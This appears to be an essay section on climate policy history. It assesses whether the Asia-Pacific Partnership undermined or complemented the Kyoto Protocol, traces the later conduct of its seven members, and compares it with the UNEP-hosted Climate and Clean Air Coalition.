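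Even the Partnership's supporters had modest expectations. In 2006, Australian government economists estimated that spreading its technologies worldwide could leave global emissions 23 per cent lower in 2050 than they would otherwise be. One critic pointed out that emissions would still more than double in that scenario.

The Partnership formally ended on 5 April 2011, according to the Asian Development Bank's page *Regional Public Goods*. Yu writes that the United States ended it with a significant number of projects unfinished. The task forces on cement, steel and power generation continued under a new partnership on industrial energy use, part of the Clean Energy Ministerial. The United States had started the Ministerial in 2010 to help governments improve their energy policies, and it grew to 24 members. Yu thinks the Ministerial lasted because it gave governments something they wanted,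 whereas the Partnership had mostly served companies.

### An alternative to Kyoto or a way to reach China and India

Critics had good reason to suspect that the Partnership was a rival to Kyoto. Robert Zoellick, the American official who announced it, said that it complemented Kyoto, but he also called its approach a "better way" to deal with climate change. Australia's environment minister called Kyoto a failure. Both governments had rejected the treaty and were under pressure to show that they had a climate policy, and the Partnership gave them one without targets. This fits the pattern of competitive regime creation.

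McGee and Taplin (2009), in *The role of the Asia Pacific Partnership in discursive contestation*, argue that the Partnership mattered less for its projects than for promoting the idea that governments should mainly help markets spread clean technology and leave targets voluntary. They also argue that the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada used the Partnership to resist deeper cuts by rich countries after 2012. Taplin and McGee (2010), in *The Asia‐Pacific Partnership*, add that the Partnership contravened the UN convention's principle that rich countries should take on more of the burden because they did more to cause the problem.

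Kellow (2010), in *Is the Asia‐Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, defends the Partnership by arguing that Kyoto had failed because important countries had made no commitments and some of those that had were not meeting them. In Kellow's view, a group of seven countries with more than half of the world's emissions could at least build understanding among the countries that mattered most.

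Kellow is right about Kyoto's coverage. Neither the United States nor China had a binding limit, so the treaty could not have stopped global emissions from rising even if every other country had met its target. But including the largest emitters in the Partnership helps only if they emit less, and the Partnership never asked them to. Its defenders have a stronger argument about the factory visits. A Japanese engineer can help fix a Chinese kiln that wastes coal without a treaty, whatever the Chinese government thinks of Kyoto.

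Taplin and McGee did not think rivalry between the Partnership and the Kyoto Protocol was inevitable. They suggested that members could link their planned markets in emission permits. To truly complement the Protocol, they wrote, the Partnership would need, among other things, adequate funding and an assessment of how much its projects cut emissions. The Partnership closed the next year without having met either condition.

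### What the seven members did

| Member | Position under Kyoto in 2006 | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Had not ratified | Ratified in December 2007 and accepted a second target for 2013–2020 |
| Canada (joined 2007) | Target of 6 per cent below 1990 | Announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw |
| China | Ratified, no target | Pledged in 2009 to cut emissions per unit of GDP |
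| India | Ratified, no target | Made a similar pledge in 2009 |
| Japan | Target of 6 per cent below 1990 | Met it with the help of forests and purchased credits, but refused a second one |
| South Korea | Ratified, no target | Pledged in 2009 to keep emissions below their expected path |
| United States | Had not ratified | Never ratified, but made a voluntary pledge in 2009 |

Australia is the clearest evidence against the claim that the Partnership replaced Kyoto. Labor won the November 2007 election after promising to ratify Kyoto, and Kevin Rudd signed the papers on his first day as prime minister. Australia also stayed in the Partnership and still chaired two of its task forces in 2009, according to a Partnership fact sheet. It would have had little reason to ratify Kyoto if the Partnership had been a comfortable substitute. However, ratifying required less of Australia than it seemed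 to, because the country's target allowed its emissions to rise to 8 per cent above the 1990 level.

The Partnership can't have caused the United States to reject Kyoto, because the rejection came first. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and President Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. At most, the Partnership made it easier to keep refusing. Before joining the Partnership, Canada's government had also said it would miss its Kyoto target, and Canada left Kyoto only after the Partnership had closed.

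Japan provides better evidence for the critics. At the UN talks in Bali in December 2007, Japanese negotiators argued for industry-by-industry agreements instead of binding national targets, using language that Yu traces to the Partnership. Three years later Japan refused to accept a second target under Kyoto, objecting that a treaty without American or Chinese limits covered too little of the world's emissions. The Partnership had given Japanese industry a working example of the approach it preferred. But Japanese business had opposed binding limits since the 1990s, and the country's exporters competed with American and Chinese firms, so Japan might well have refused even without the Partnership.

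The promises that China and India made in 2009 are weak evidence that a small group like the Partnership builds trust. Both countries were under heavy pressure before that year's UN summit in Copenhagen, and Yu found no direct evidence that taking part in the Partnership had changed developing countries' views.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments replaced Kyoto's internationally negotiated limits, which applied only to rich countries, with targets that each country set for itself. This was much closer to what the United States had wanted in 2005. However, governments made the change inside the UN process, which kept its members and took on new tasks, such as reviewing every country's reports.

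How much the Partnership contributed to this is unclear. Yu credits it with making small climate clubs and cooperation with business more normal, and says it inspired several later groups. But McGee and Taplin saw its ideas losing influence in 2009, after the changes of government in the United States and Australia. Opposition in the US Senate and the growth of China's emissions would probably have been enough on their own to end Kyoto's model.

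The founders therefore mostly kept their promise not to replace Kyoto, though perhaps only because the Partnership was too small and poorly funded to do so. They did much less to keep their promise to complement it. The Partnership did some useful engineering work, but nobody can say how much this reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

### A coalition with a UN host

A year after the Partnership closed, the United States helped to found another voluntary climate group, this one hosted by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The Climate and Clean Air Coalition began in February 2012 with Bangladesh, Canada, Ghana, Mexico, Sweden, the United States and UNEP as founders. It works on pollutants such as methane and soot, which warm the planet but leave the air much sooner than carbon dioxide. Its founders promised to supplement the UN climate talks, not replace them.

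The Coalition is non-binding, as the Partnership was, but UNEP hosts its secretariat in Paris. As host, UNEP lends the Coalition its legal personality and administration. It employs the staff, signs contracts and holds the money in a trust fund, while the Coalition's members decide what to work on. The Coalition therefore has close ties to the UN without needing a relationship agreement.

Members of the Partnership each paid for their own projects and accounted for the money at home, whereas organisations that receive money from the Coalition's fund must report their spending to UNEP under UN financial rules. This makes the money easier to trace, but it is still hard to show how much a project reduced pollution.

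The Coalition also grew far more than the Partnership, which had seven members when it closed. It now has more than 80 member countries, many in Africa and Latin America, along with charities and international organisations. UNEP's name explains only part of the difference. The Coalition was also meant to grow from the start and offers poorer members money and expert help, whereas the Partnership was a selected group of large economies.

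Trust is harder to measure, but a UN secretariat probably made it easier for other donors to contribute, since they were not giving their money to the US State Department. It also made the Coalition less dependent on one government's support. The Partnership ended when the US government lost interest, but the Coalition continued through President Trump's first term. India, which had worried that a focus on soot would shift the burden of climate policy to developing countries, joined in 2019.

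The comparison is not entirely fair to the Partnership, because the Coalition had an easier problem. Cutting soot improves the health of people nearby, so a government gains from it whatever others do. By 2012 the American government also supported the UN talks, so other countries had less reason to suspect that the Coalition was meant to undermine the talks.

The Coalition has also contributed work to a binding UN treaty. It paid for surveys of how much developing countries used hydrofluorocarbons, powerful warming gases found in fridges and air conditioners. In 2016 governments agreed to phase these gases down by amending the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Many governments had wanted such an amendment for years, so the surveys were a modest help at most.

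Hosting has not solved the problem of major powers staying out. China, the largest methane emitter, took part in the Partnership but has not joined the Coalition, and atmospheric methane has continued to rise.
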